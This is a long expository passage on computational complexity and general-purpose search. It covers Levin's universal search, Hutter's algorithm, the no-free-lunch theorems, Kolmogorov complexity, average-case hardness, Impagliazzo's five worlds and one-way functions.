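We can easily work out how slow Levin's process is. Suppose that some program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check its answer. After $T$ steps in total, that program has had $T \cdot 2^{-\ell}$ steps. It finishes when this reaches $t$, so the whole process takes at most

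$$T = 2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

steps. For a 100-bit solver, the slowdown is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If the solver took a thousand steps, which is a microsecond on the machine in the earlier table, Levin's process could take 40 quadrillion years. And 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text. Each further bit doubles the time, and useful solvers have many thousands of bits.

Levin's process is never much worse than trying every plan, because one of the programs it runs prints the right plan. If the plan consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, that program needs 50 bits for the choices and a few more for the instruction to print them. The process improves on trying every plan only if a shorter program can compute the right one quickly enough.

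The factor $2^{\ell}$ is enormous, but it does not depend on the size of the problem. If P = NP, some program of fixed length finds solutions to all solvable SAT formulas in polynomial time. For that program, $2^{\ell}$ is a constant, and a constant times a polynomial is still a polynomial. Levin's process would therefore also solve those formulas in polynomial time, even if nobody knew which program was finding the solutions. We could write Levin's process today, so if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions, but we can't tell that it runs in polynomial time.

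The process has two other weaknesses. It relies on quick checking, so it is of little use when a single check takes exponential time. It also runs forever if there is no solution, so, as Hutter notes, it doesn't answer the yes-or-no form of SAT. We can run an exhaustive search alongside it that returns "no" once every plan has failed, but that search takes exponential time.

### Hutter's faster version

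Hutter found a way to replace the factor of $2^{\ell}$ with a factor of 5. His algorithm starts from an exact description of the problem, which may be a correct but slow program. It then divides its time among three activities:

- 10% goes on listing every possible mathematical proof and looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time bound.
- 10% goes on calculating those time bounds for the input at hand, to see which program should be fastest.
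- 80% goes on running the program that currently has the lowest time bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on.

Suppose that some program $p$ provably solves the problem in at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input $x$. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot (\text{time to calculate } t_p(x)) + c_p$$

steps, where $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on the input. The 5 comes from the third activity. Restarting with a doubled allowance wastes some steps, but the total is at most four times $t_p(x)$. Since this activity gets only 80% of the time, we divide 4 by 0.8 and get 5.

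The exponential running time has moved into the constants. Hutter's bound on $c_p$ is proportional to $2^{L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the proof about $p$, since the algorithm may have to go through all shorter proofs first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the bound is more than $10^{300}$ steps. The algorithm takes these steps only once per input, whatever its size, so they become insignificant for large enough inputs, but no one could store an input nearly that large. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" and offered his result partly as a warning about theorems that ignore constants.

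Hutter's version works on some problems that Levin's cannot handle, because it proves that its programs are correct instead of checking their answers, but it ignores any program that cannot be proved correct. If P = NP but no fast SAT solver could be proved both correct and fast, Levin's process could still use such a solver, while Hutter's could not.

### A table of every answer

In principle, none of this machinery is necessary for specifications up to a given length, because we could look up the solutions in a finite table like the one described earlier. This works even for the halting problem, since some finite table correctly lists which programs of up to 1,000 bits stop, although no general method can fill in such tables for every length.

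The table would be impractically large. There are $2^{N+1} - 1$ strings of up to $N$ bits, so for $N = 1{,}000$ the table has about $2 \times 10^{301}$ possible entries. Even a table for strings of up to 300 bits, or about 37 characters, would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

Aaronson applies such a table to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages to tell a computer program from a person. If a conversation contains at most $10^{20}$ bits, a table could list every possible conversation so far, with a suitable reply to each, and a program using it would pass the test. Computability theory therefore cannot rule out passing the test, and any obstacle must lie in the time or memory required. The same is true of solving all specifications up to a fixed length.

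We might still hope to compress the table by replacing it with circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that takes inputs of one length, and we can use a different circuit for each length. It doesn't matter how we find the circuits, so they could contain the results of centuries of calculation, or of training. If their size grew only polynomially with input length, we could perhaps build them.

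In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a reason to doubt that such circuits exist for SAT. It involves the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult kinds of question. NP problems ask whether some plan works. One level up, a question might ask whether every move an opponent could make has a reply that works. Higher levels have more alternating moves. Most theorists expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not. Karp and Lipton proved that if SAT had circuits of polynomial size, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, meaning that higher levels would contain no new problems.

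The proof uses the same method we used to recover a map colouring from yes-or-no answers. A circuit that computes whether a formula has a solution can also be used to find one, and so to find a good reply to any given move. We can therefore choose one circuit in advance and use it to compute every reply. We can check each reply, so we don't need to trust the circuit. "For every move, there is a reply that works" then becomes "there is a circuit whose reply works for every move". This swaps the order of "for every" and "there is", and repeating the swap reduces any longer series of moves to two.

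The theorem implies that anyone who expects small circuits for SAT, in effect a compact table of answers to every formula, must also expect the hierarchy to collapse, which most theorists think unlikely. It does not prove that such circuits are impossible, because nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse. If P = NP, it collapses completely. The theorem also counts against fast randomised methods, since small circuits can do anything that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can do.

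The statement that no process can solve every compactly specifiable problem therefore needs to include a budget. Levin's process solves every specification that has a solution, but no process is known to do so within a feasible budget. If the time limits are written in marks, no polynomial-time process can do it unless P = NP. If they are written in digits, no polynomial-time process can do it, whether or not P = NP. Unlimited running time is not enough only when the problems have no time limit, because no process can then recognise every case where the search will never succeed.

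## Does it help that the problems are short to state?

A process that fails on some specifications can still be very useful if those specifications are rare or strange. We might also hope that compactly specifiable problems are easier, as a group, than problems in general, because they are short to state. People often confuse two results that bear on this hope. The no-free-lunch theorems concern all possible problems, hardly any of which have short descriptions. The other result, a theorem about problems weighted by their simplicity, gives a much better reason to doubt that shortness helps.

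### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied optimisers that look for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function. Such an optimiser picks a point, learns the function's value there, and uses all the values seen so far to pick a new point. They proved that all such optimisers do equally well on average over every possible function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. On average, hill climbing, which moves to higher neighbouring points, finds the maximum no sooner than hill descending, which moves to lower ones, or picking points at random.

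The 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points show why. Suppose the optimiser tries the first point and finds a 0, which leaves eight possible functions. At each of the other three points, four of these eight have a 1, so the optimiser has an even chance of finding a 1 whichever point it tries next. The same is true at every later step, so no method can use the values already seen to predict the rest.

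Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisers tie, on every measure based on the values they find, if and only if any two functions with the same histogram are equally likely. Two functions have the same histogram if each value occurs as many times in one as in the other, so that one is a rearrangement of the other.

For example, the four functions with a single 1 meet this condition if they are equally likely, so every optimiser needs 2.5 tries on average to find the 1. If we add a fifth, equally likely function with 1s at the first and second points, but leave out the other five functions with two 1s, trying the points in order takes 2.2 tries on average, while trying them in reverse takes 2.6.

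Only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty subsets of the 16 functions meet the condition. This count is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody chooses those by picking sets of functions at random. But Igel and Toussaint also show that the condition fails for any set of functions that cannot jump from the lowest value to the highest between neighbouring points, because rearranging the points would create such jumps. Many practical problems have a limit of this kind. For example, swapping two stops on a long delivery route usually changes its length by only a small part of the difference between the best and worst routes.

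Wolpert and Macready warned that structure in a problem justifies choosing one optimiser over another only if someone knows what the structure is and the chosen algorithm exploits it. Their warning rightly applies to anyone who tests an optimiser on a few sample problems and then calls it good in general.

### How few functions have short descriptions

The theorems give equal weight to all functions, and almost all functions are too irregular to describe briefly. For example, there are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are $2^{1024}$ functions that give "yes" or "no" for each input. But there are fewer than $2^{100}$ binary strings shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one in $2^{924}$ of these functions can have a description that short, whatever language we use.

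An optimiser's performance on these compact functions therefore has almost no effect on its average over all functions. With 1,024 points to try, one optimiser can beat another by at most 1,023 tries on any function. Even if it did so on every compact function, it could balance this by losing by an average of less than $2^{-914}$ of a try on each of the others. The theorems are therefore compatible with large differences between optimisers on every problem that anyone could write down, although they are sometimes cited as proof that general-purpose optimisation is impossible.

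### What changes when the process can read the checker

The theorems also assume that the optimiser learns about the function only by trying points. Wolpert and Macready excluded methods such as branch and bound, which examines partly completed plans and discards a group of plans when it can show that none of them will be good enough. But general-purpose search receives the full specification, including the checker's code and the data.

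In the puzzle of choosing from eight numbers to make 200, an optimiser might learn only whether each selection passes. If each of the 256 selections is equally likely to be the correct one, the optimiser needs 128.5 tries on average, whatever method it uses. A process that can read the numbers and the target can work out the correct selection from the totals of the two halves, as before, and submit it on its first try.

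Counting tries also leaves out running time, which complexity theory measures. A process could read a specification, calculate for 40 trillion years and then submit the right plan, and this would count as a single try under Wolpert and Macready's measure. They placed running time outside the scope of their results and described their approach as complementary to computational complexity. The no-free-lunch theorems would still hold if P = NP, because the optimisers they cover lack information that calculation cannot supply. NP-hardness concerns processes that have all the information but must still do the calculation.

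### Giving simple functions more weight

To find out whether simplicity helps, we need to measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops, no matter how long the program runs. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, because a short program can print either. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Switching programming languages changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed amount, because we can always add a translator to the program.

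The universal distribution gives each string a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Levin's universal search divides computing time in a similar way, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share of $2^{-\ell}$. We can picture the universal distribution as the distribution of outputs from a computer whose program we write by tossing a coin for each bit.

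The distribution is called universal because, for any distribution $P$ that a computer can calculate, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the string's probability under $P$. The fraction is roughly $2^{-K(P)}$, where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program for calculating $P$.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the uniform average with these weights. They proved that once the set of points is large enough, some optimisers find the maximum in fewer tries on average than others. For example, a function might be 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Its description is short if the 1 is at the first point, but needs about 40 more bits to give the position if the 1 is at an arbitrary point among a trillion. These two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, which breaks the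 condition for a tie.

They also proved that the advantage over random search is at most a constant factor, so even the best optimiser needs an average number of tries that grows in proportion to the number of points. This is also because of the functions with a single 1. All of them are fairly simple, since 40 bits are enough to give any position among a trillion, so together they keep a fixed share of the probability however many points there are. But each 0 that the optimiser finds rules out only that position, so if all positions are equally likely, it has to try about half the points on average.

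The constants make this limit weaker than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues calculate that for an optimiser with a 100-bit description, their general bound may guarantee only that it tries about $2^{-100}$ of the points. If there are a trillion points, that is far less than one point. They conclude that there is little reason for pessimism.

Their optimisers also cannot read the function's code. A process that could read "1 at point 5,317 and 0 everywhere else" would go straight to point 5,317. We need a different theorem to learn whether simplicity helps a process that receives the whole specification.

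### When the average case is as hard as the worst

Li and Vitányi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that if inputs follow the universal distribution, any algorithm that always finishes has an average running time within a constant factor of its worst-case running time. The algorithm receives the whole input, so the theorem applies to specifications.

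Bogdanov and Trevisan, who credit Levin with the first proof of such a result, present a version about mistakes instead of running time. Take a yes-or-no problem, such as whether a logical formula has a solution, and a heuristic that always answers in polynomial time but is sometimes wrong. Suppose that, when we draw $n$-bit inputs from the universal distribution, the heuristic is wrong with probability at most $1/n^3$. We can then prove that it is wrong on only finitely many inputs:

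1. Suppose the heuristic is wrong on at least one $n$-bit input. Put all the $n$-bit inputs in dictionary order and let $x$ be the first one that it gets wrong.
2. Write a program that finds $x$. It goes through the $n$-bit inputs in order and runs two methods on each, the heuristic and a slow method that is always right, such as trying every plan. When their answers differ, it prints the input and stops.
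3. Work out the length of this program. The code for the two methods is the same for every $n$. Only the number $n$ itself changes, and we can write it, in a form that shows where it ends, in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits. So for some constant $c$,

$$K(x) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c.$$

4. Convert this length into a probability. The weight of $x$ is at least $2^{-c}/\left(n(\log_2 n)^2\right)$. Considering only $n$-bit inputs cannot reduce its probability, because their weights add up to at most 1.
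5. Compare this with the heuristic's error rate. When $n$ is large enough, $2^{-c}/\left(n(\log_2 n)^2\right)$ is greater than $1/n^3$, so this one mistake would exceed the limit for all mistakes together. The heuristic therefore makes no mistakes on inputs of that length.

The remaining mistakes are all on short inputs, and a finite table can correct them. Together, the heuristic and the table solve the problem on every input in polynomial time, so if the problem is NP-complete, then P = NP. Therefore, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-complete problem has an error rate above $1/n^3$ at infinitely many input lengths, even though the universal distribution gives much more weight to simple inputs.

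The proof works because "the first input that this heuristic gets wrong" is a short description of that input. The heuristic's first failure therefore cannot be on an input too complicated to matter.

Li and Vitányi's result about running time uses the same idea. They consider the first $n$-bit input on which the algorithm takes longest. Describing this input requires specifying $n$, but so, in effect, does describing any other $n$-bit string. The slowest input therefore has at least a fixed share of the total weight of the $n$-bit strings, so the average running time is within a constant factor of the worst. *When Average Case is the Worst Case* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the intuition that if an algorithm has only a few bad inputs, each has a short description and is therefore more likely to occur.

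Li and Vitányi's example is Quicksort, a standard sorting method. It takes about $n \log_2 n$ steps on average if the items are in random order, which is 20 million steps for a million items. But the basic version typically takes about $n^2$ steps if the list is already sorted or nearly so, which is a trillion steps for the same number of items. Sorted lists are among the simplest lists to describe, so under the universal distribution Quicksort takes about $n^2$ steps on average. Sorted lists are also common in practice, so programmers often use a randomised version of Quicksort or a different method.

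### Why the failing input may never turn up

The theorem guarantees the failing input some probability, but it can be tiny. If the heuristic and the slow method together take up 100 bits, the guaranteed probability is around $2^{-100}$, or one in $10^{30}$. Real solvers are much longer, and each additional bit halves that probability. Li and Vitányi note that the result is strongest when the worst inputs have a very short description. For Quicksort, the description can be as short as "a sorted list", and the problem occurs in practice. For a large solver, the shortest description of a failing input might have to include most of the solver's code.

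No computer can calculate the universal distribution exactly, either. To find $K(x)$, we would have to know whether any shorter program will eventually print $x$, and we have no general way to tell because the halting problem is undecidable.

Even a short description may be useless for producing the input. The program in the proof may have to run the slow method on all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, which is about $10^{30}$ inputs for $n = 100$. Kolmogorov complexity does not count this computation, but any real-world process that produced the input would have to do it or find a shortcut. A given solver may therefore never encounter the problem on which it fails.

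Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, showed that the theorem depends on allowing such hard-to-compute distributions. He called a distribution malign for a class of algorithms if it makes their average running time equal to their worst-case running time. He proved that no distribution computable in polynomial time is malign for all algorithms whose running time grows faster than the length of the input.

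Li and Vitányi nevertheless argued that the universal distribution is a better guide to practice than the uniform one, because if some computable process generates the inputs, the probability of a typical input is close to its universal probability. This is true of typical inputs, but the input on which a solver fails may be one that the process never generates. The universal distribution gives some weight to everything that any computable process might produce, so a heuristic that rarely fails under it will also rarely fail under any particular computable distribution, apart from a constant factor. But a solver could fail often under the universal distribution and never fail on the problems that come up in a shipping office.

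A solver is more likely to fail on problems chosen by an opponent who knows how it works than on problems that arise without regard to it. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, prove that if SAT is hard in the worst case for randomised polynomial-time algorithms, then for each such algorithm a computer can efficiently generate inputs from a distribution on which it often errs. The distribution depends on the algorithm, and they stress that they have not found a single distribution that defeats every algorithm.

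### The solution is also short to describe

If a problem with a short specification has a solution, it has one with a short description, namely "the first plan, in dictionary order, that passes this specification". A program can contain the specification and a few lines of code to try every plan in order until one passes. The Kolmogorov complexity of the first solution is therefore at most the length of the specification plus a constant, even if the solution runs to millions of symbols. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fact in one of its proofs. Given a device that instantly answers sufficiently hard yes-or-no questions, a computer can quickly produce the first solution from the problem.

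The specification thus determines the solution, and the only obstacle is computing it. A program that tries every plan in order can be short, but it may be very slow. One that contains the right plan is fast, but it may be about as long as the plan. Levin's universal search can do much better than trying every plan only if some program for the problem is both short and fast.

If P = NP, a single program could find the first solution to any solvable specification in polynomial time, as long as the time limit is written in marks. It would settle the choices one at a time, as we did for the map colouring. If P ≠ NP, no such program exists, and some families of short problems have solutions that are easy to describe but slow to compute.

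The optimisers in the no-free-lunch theorems face the opposite difficulty, because they could calculate forever without learning the value at a point they have not tried. People making plans often face both difficulties. They can't work out which shops are open by thinking harder, so they have to look up the opening hours. Once they have the hours, the rest of the planning is computation.

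## Are typical problems easier than the worst ones?

The universal distribution gives some weight to problems that nobody could produce in a feasible time, such as the first input that a large solver gets wrong. A fairer test of general-purpose search would use only problems that an efficient process could generate. Theorists call a distribution samplable if a polynomial-time program that uses random bits can produce problems from it. For the number puzzle, the program could pick fifty random numbers, add up a random half of them and use the total as the target. As Bogdanov and Trevisan note, one can argue that every distribution found in nature is samplable. A shipping office or a chip designer, for example, can do only a limited amount of computation in producing a problem.

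### What "easy on average" means

A polynomial average running time does not work as a definition of "easy on average," because switching machines can make the average exponential. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every $n$-bit input except one, on which it takes $2^n$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so the average is only about $n^2 + 1$. On a machine that squares every running time, the ordinary inputs take $n^4$ steps, which is still polynomial, but the exceptional input takes $2^{2n}$, which pushes the average above $2^n$. A polynomial median does not work either, since an algorithm could have one and still take exponential time on 30% of inputs.

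Levin's definition permits long running times if they are rare enough. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gives an equivalent version in which the user chooses a failure rate $\delta$. In time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, the algorithm must solve all but a fraction $\delta$ of the problems and answer "don't know" on the rest. Cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million can therefore multiply the running time by at most a fixed power of a thousand.

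A weaker definition allows wrong answers if they are rare. This difference matters a great deal for random formulas.

### Random 3-SAT

To generate a random 3-SAT formula, we pick three variables at random for each clause and toss a coin to decide whether to negate each one. The difficulty of solving the formula depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that most random formulas have solutions if the ratio is below about 4.27, and most have none if it is above. Standard backtracking solvers, which set variables one by one and back up when a clause fails, take longest near that ratio. With far fewer clauses, there are so many solutions that the solver soon finds one. With far more, each wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction. Near 4.27, the solver can set many variables before an early wrong choice leads to a contradiction.

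We can partly explain the change from solvable to unsolvable by counting. A random setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values fails. With $n$ variables and $rn$ clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{rn}.$$

The average number of solutions falls below 1 when the ratio $r$ of clauses to variables exceeds about 5.19, so formulas well above that ratio almost never have solutions. Most formulas already have no solutions at lower ratios, where a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions keep the average high. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is over 200,000 solutions, although roughly half the formulas have none.

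Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider formulas with 1,000 clauses per variable. With 50 variables, the average number of solutions is about $2^{-9582}$, so a program that always answers "no" is almost never wrong, although it never proves anything. Liu and Pass call it an open question whether any efficient algorithm can avoid all mistakes on such formulas while rarely answering "don't know". These formulas are therefore trivially easy under the definition that allows rare errors, but they may be hard under Levin's definition.

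### Random specifications

A general-purpose search method could be tested on random specifications, with the checker, the data and the time limit all chosen by chance. This test would be demanding, because Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if bounded halting is easy on average for random specifications, then every problem in NP is easy on average for every samplable distribution.

The argument is simplest for distributions whose probabilities are quick to calculate. We compress each problem so that more likely problems get shorter codes, which makes the codes look like random strings. Then we write a checker that decompresses its data and runs the original check. If this checker is 1,000 bits long, a random specification has a probability of roughly $2^{-1000}$ of containing it. That probability does not shrink as the problems grow, so a solver with a low enough failure rate on random specifications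 must also do well on the original problem.

The fraction is far too small to guarantee anything for a real solver. A solver could fail on every specification containing that checker and still have an overall failure rate of only $2^{-1000}$. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that theorists have not yet found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems with natural distributions.

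### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard NP problems are on average. He set aside practical questions, such as whether an $n^{100}$ algorithm would be useful.

| World | What is true there | What general-purpose search could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or fast randomised algorithms solve everything in NP. | It could solve every specification whose time limit is written in marks. |
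| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average for every samplable distribution. | It could solve nearly every problem that an efficient process generates. |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. | It would often fail on some easily generated problems, but nobody could efficiently generate such problems together with their solutions. |
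| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible. | It would often fail on some problems whose setters know the solutions. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible, so strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel. | It would also fail to work out secrets that strangers had agreed on in public. |

Impagliazzo illustrated the worlds with a story about a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who tries to humiliate the young Gauss with problems whose answers Grouse can later show to the class. In Algorithmica, Grouse has no chance. In Heuristica, he might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day. In Pessiland, he can easily stump Gauss, but he can't solve the problem either. Minicrypt and Cryptomania are the only worlds where Grouse can set a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then reveal the answer.

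Impagliazzo found a way in which Heuristica is worse than Algorithmica, and it matters for any process that calls itself on subproblems. In Heuristica, the time to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to produce. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as producing it, and that each problem comes from the solution to the last, so that producing it takes all the time spent so far. If the first problem takes one second to produce and two to solve, we reach the second after 3 seconds, the third after 9, the fourth after 27 and the twenty-first after about 110 years. A planner that generates each subproblem from the solution to the last could slow down in this way even if nearly all the problems it received from outside were easy.

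Impagliazzo wrote that in Pessiland generic problem-solving would fail in most fields, but some impressive general methods would still work. For instance, a computer could learn to predict an unknown program's behaviour by watching its inputs and outputs, as long as the inputs came from a samplable distribution.

In 1995 he thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, because RSA encryption was secure as far as anyone knew, but he warned against treating this as settled. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira write in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that we still do not know which world we live in. Even in Cryptomania, only some samplable distributions have to be hard, so the problems that reach a shipping office could all be easy.

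### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that gives the same output.

The function that Bitcoin miners compute is a plausible practical example. It applies SHA-256 twice, a standard procedure that turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits called a hash. Suppose someone hashes a secret input and asks us to find any input with the same hash. The specification consists of the function's code, the 256 bits and a short time limit, and it fits on a page or two. Checking a proposed input takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer.

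If we have no better method than guessing, each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$, so we need about $2^{256}$, or $1.2 \times 10^{77}$, guesses on average. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), all the world's Bitcoin miners together were computing about $1.04 \times 10^{21}$ hashes a second in late November 2026. At that speed, the search would take

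$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{77}}{1.04 \times 10^{21}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{56} \text{ seconds},$$

or about $3.5 \times 10^{48}$ years. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old.

Bitcoin miners solve a much easier version of this problem about every ten minutes. They need a hash below a certain value, which at late November's difficulty meant one starting with about 79 zero bits. Matching all 256 bits would double the expected work another 177 times.

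The calculation assumes that guessing is the best method, which nobody has proved. A single hash function with a fixed output length also cannot be one-way in the theorists' sense, which concerns growing input sizes. But the example illustrates how, in Minicrypt, anyone could write a short, easily checked specification, know that it had a solution, and be confident that no feasible search would find one.

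One-way functions would also limit learning from examples. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a family of functions, each with a secret key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. No efficient learner could predict the next output from earlier ones, even though a small circuit containing the key can compute it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira point out that this does not contradict the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical learning algorithms can learn every small circuit.

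### A compression problem that decides the matter

Liu and Pass showed that the existence of one-way functions depends on the difficulty of a single compression problem. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ is a fixed polynomial in the length of $x$. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$ can be computed by running every short program for $t$ steps and seeing which ones print $x$, but this takes exponential time.

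Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. This means that, for some polynomial $p$, every efficient randomised algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, once $n$ is large enough. Estimating $K^t(x)$ is easy, because it is close to $n$ for almost every string, so the difficulty lies in computing it exactly.

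To build a one-way function from this problem, Liu and Pass used a function that takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could compute $K^t(x)$ by searching for a 1-bit program that prints $x$, then a 2-bit program, and so on until they found one. So if $K^t$ is mildly hard, this function is mildly hard to invert, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function.

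The proof in the other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from one-way functions. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The longer string has a short, fast description, the generator's code plus the seed, while a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ correctly on every string could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that was right on only most strings might fail on all the generator's outputs, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and keeps nearly all of its randomness, which makes its outputs too common for such an algorithm to fail on all of them.

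General-purpose search accepts specifications such as "Find a program of at most $s$ bits that prints $x$ within $t$ steps." A process that found the shortest such program in polynomial time for nearly every random $x$ would break every encryption scheme that relies on one-way functions.

### Computational depth

If a problem is easy on average, we can say more about which inputs might still be hard. The computational depth of a string is the gap between the length of its shortest fast description and that of its shortest description of any kind:

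$$K^t(x) - K(x).$$

A deep string has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. A million zeros have almost no depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A typical random string has almost none either, because its shortest description and its shortest fast description are both about as long as the string. The first $n$-bit input that a heuristic gets wrong could be deep. If its short description takes $2^n$ steps to unpack, its shortest fast description may have nearly $n$ bits.

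In 2009 Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved, under a strong assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones, that a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution if and only if some algorithm solves every input $x$ in time

$$2^{O(K^t(x) - K(x) + \log n)}.$$

Here $t$ can be a polynomial of any degree, although the constants may depend on the degree. The running time is thus exponential only in the depth. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain how they and Marius Zimand removed the assumption. They let the fast description's program also read a public random string, which doesn't count towards the program's length. For at least two thirds of these strings, a program of the required length must exist.

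We can see why ease on average limits the running time in this way by leaving out small factors:

1. Sort the $n$-bit inputs into groups, so that all those in a group take about $2^i$ steps to solve and have a shortest fast description of $j$ bits.
2. Suppose that a group has about $2^r$ members. We can describe any member by its position in a list of the group, which takes about $r$ bits, so $K(x)$ is at most about $r$.
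3. Generate inputs by running randomly chosen programs for a polynomial number of steps. This distribution is samplable, and it gives each member of the group a probability of at least about $2^{-j}$, so the whole group has at least about $2^{r-j}$.
4. Since the problem is easy on average, inputs that take $2^i$ steps can have a total probability of at most about $2^{-\varepsilon i}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Therefore $\varepsilon i$ is at most about $j - r$, which is at most about the depth of $x$.

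An efficient process rarely produces deep strings. The probability that its output's depth exceeds a small multiple of $\log n$ by $k$ bits is at most about $2^{-k}$. So in Heuristica, the hard problems would be those that took a long computation to create. A problem with a short specification copied from today's delivery list would almost certainly be easy, but one that someone had spent years constructing might not be.

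Depth does not explain all hardness if one-way functions exist. A 256-bit hash of a random input is shallow, because the shortest program that prints it is about 256 bits long, no matter how much time the program is allowed. Yet finding an input that produces the hash appears infeasible. The theorem does not apply to such problems because they are not easy on average.

### Could averages be easy while worst cases are hard?

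Ruling out Heuristica requires proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average for some samplable distribution. The natural approach is a reduction that solves any instance of a problem by running an average-case solver on a series of random-looking instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, proved that no reduction that fixes all these instances in advance can work for an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

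Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, avoided such barriers by using time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. He proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every one can be solved in at most $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps in the worst case. For $n = 1{,}000$, ignoring the hidden constant, this reduces the exponent from 1,000 to about 100. If only NP is easy on average, a similar bound holds for NP problems that never have more than one solution.

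The exponent comes from an argument about depth. Suppose we repeatedly raise the time limit $t$ to a fixed power of its previous value. The shortest description of $x$ within the limit cannot get longer, and it can shrink by at most about $n$ bits in total. We can raise the limit a number of times proportional to $\log n$ before it passes $2^{n/\log n}$, so at some stage the description shrinks by only $O(n/\log n)$ bits. At that time limit, $x$ is shallow enough for a method like Antunes and Fortnow's to work within the stated bound.

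Hirahara's theorem still leaves a large gap, since $2^{n/\log n}$ is far from polynomial. Ilango and Lombardi are trying a different approach, using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code so that it still works but nobody can understand how. They argue that obfuscation can serve as a general way to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness, but they rely on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

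In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg and colleagues work out what closing the gap would take for the polynomial hierarchy. This is a necessary step towards doing it for NP, because a proof for NP would also cover the hierarchy. They prove that ruling out a Heuristica for the whole hierarchy is equivalent to linking two versions of a compression problem. In both, an algorithm must recognise strings that have a short program running within $t$ steps, where the program may get instant answers to questions from the hierarchy. The versions differ in which other strings it must reject:

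- In the standard version, it must reject strings that have no program of nearly that length even if the time limit rises to a fixed power of $t$, such as $t^2$.
- In the mild version, it must also reject strings that have no such program when the limit rises only to $t$ plus a polynomial in the length of the string.

For a string of 1,000 bits and a limit of a billion steps, the higher limit might be a billion billion steps in the standard version but only 1.001 billion in the mild one. The mild version is harder because the algorithm has to make finer distinctions. Goldberg and colleagues show that the standard version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and that the mild version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Ruling out this Heuristica therefore means proving that an efficient algorithm for the standard version would yield one for the mild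 version.

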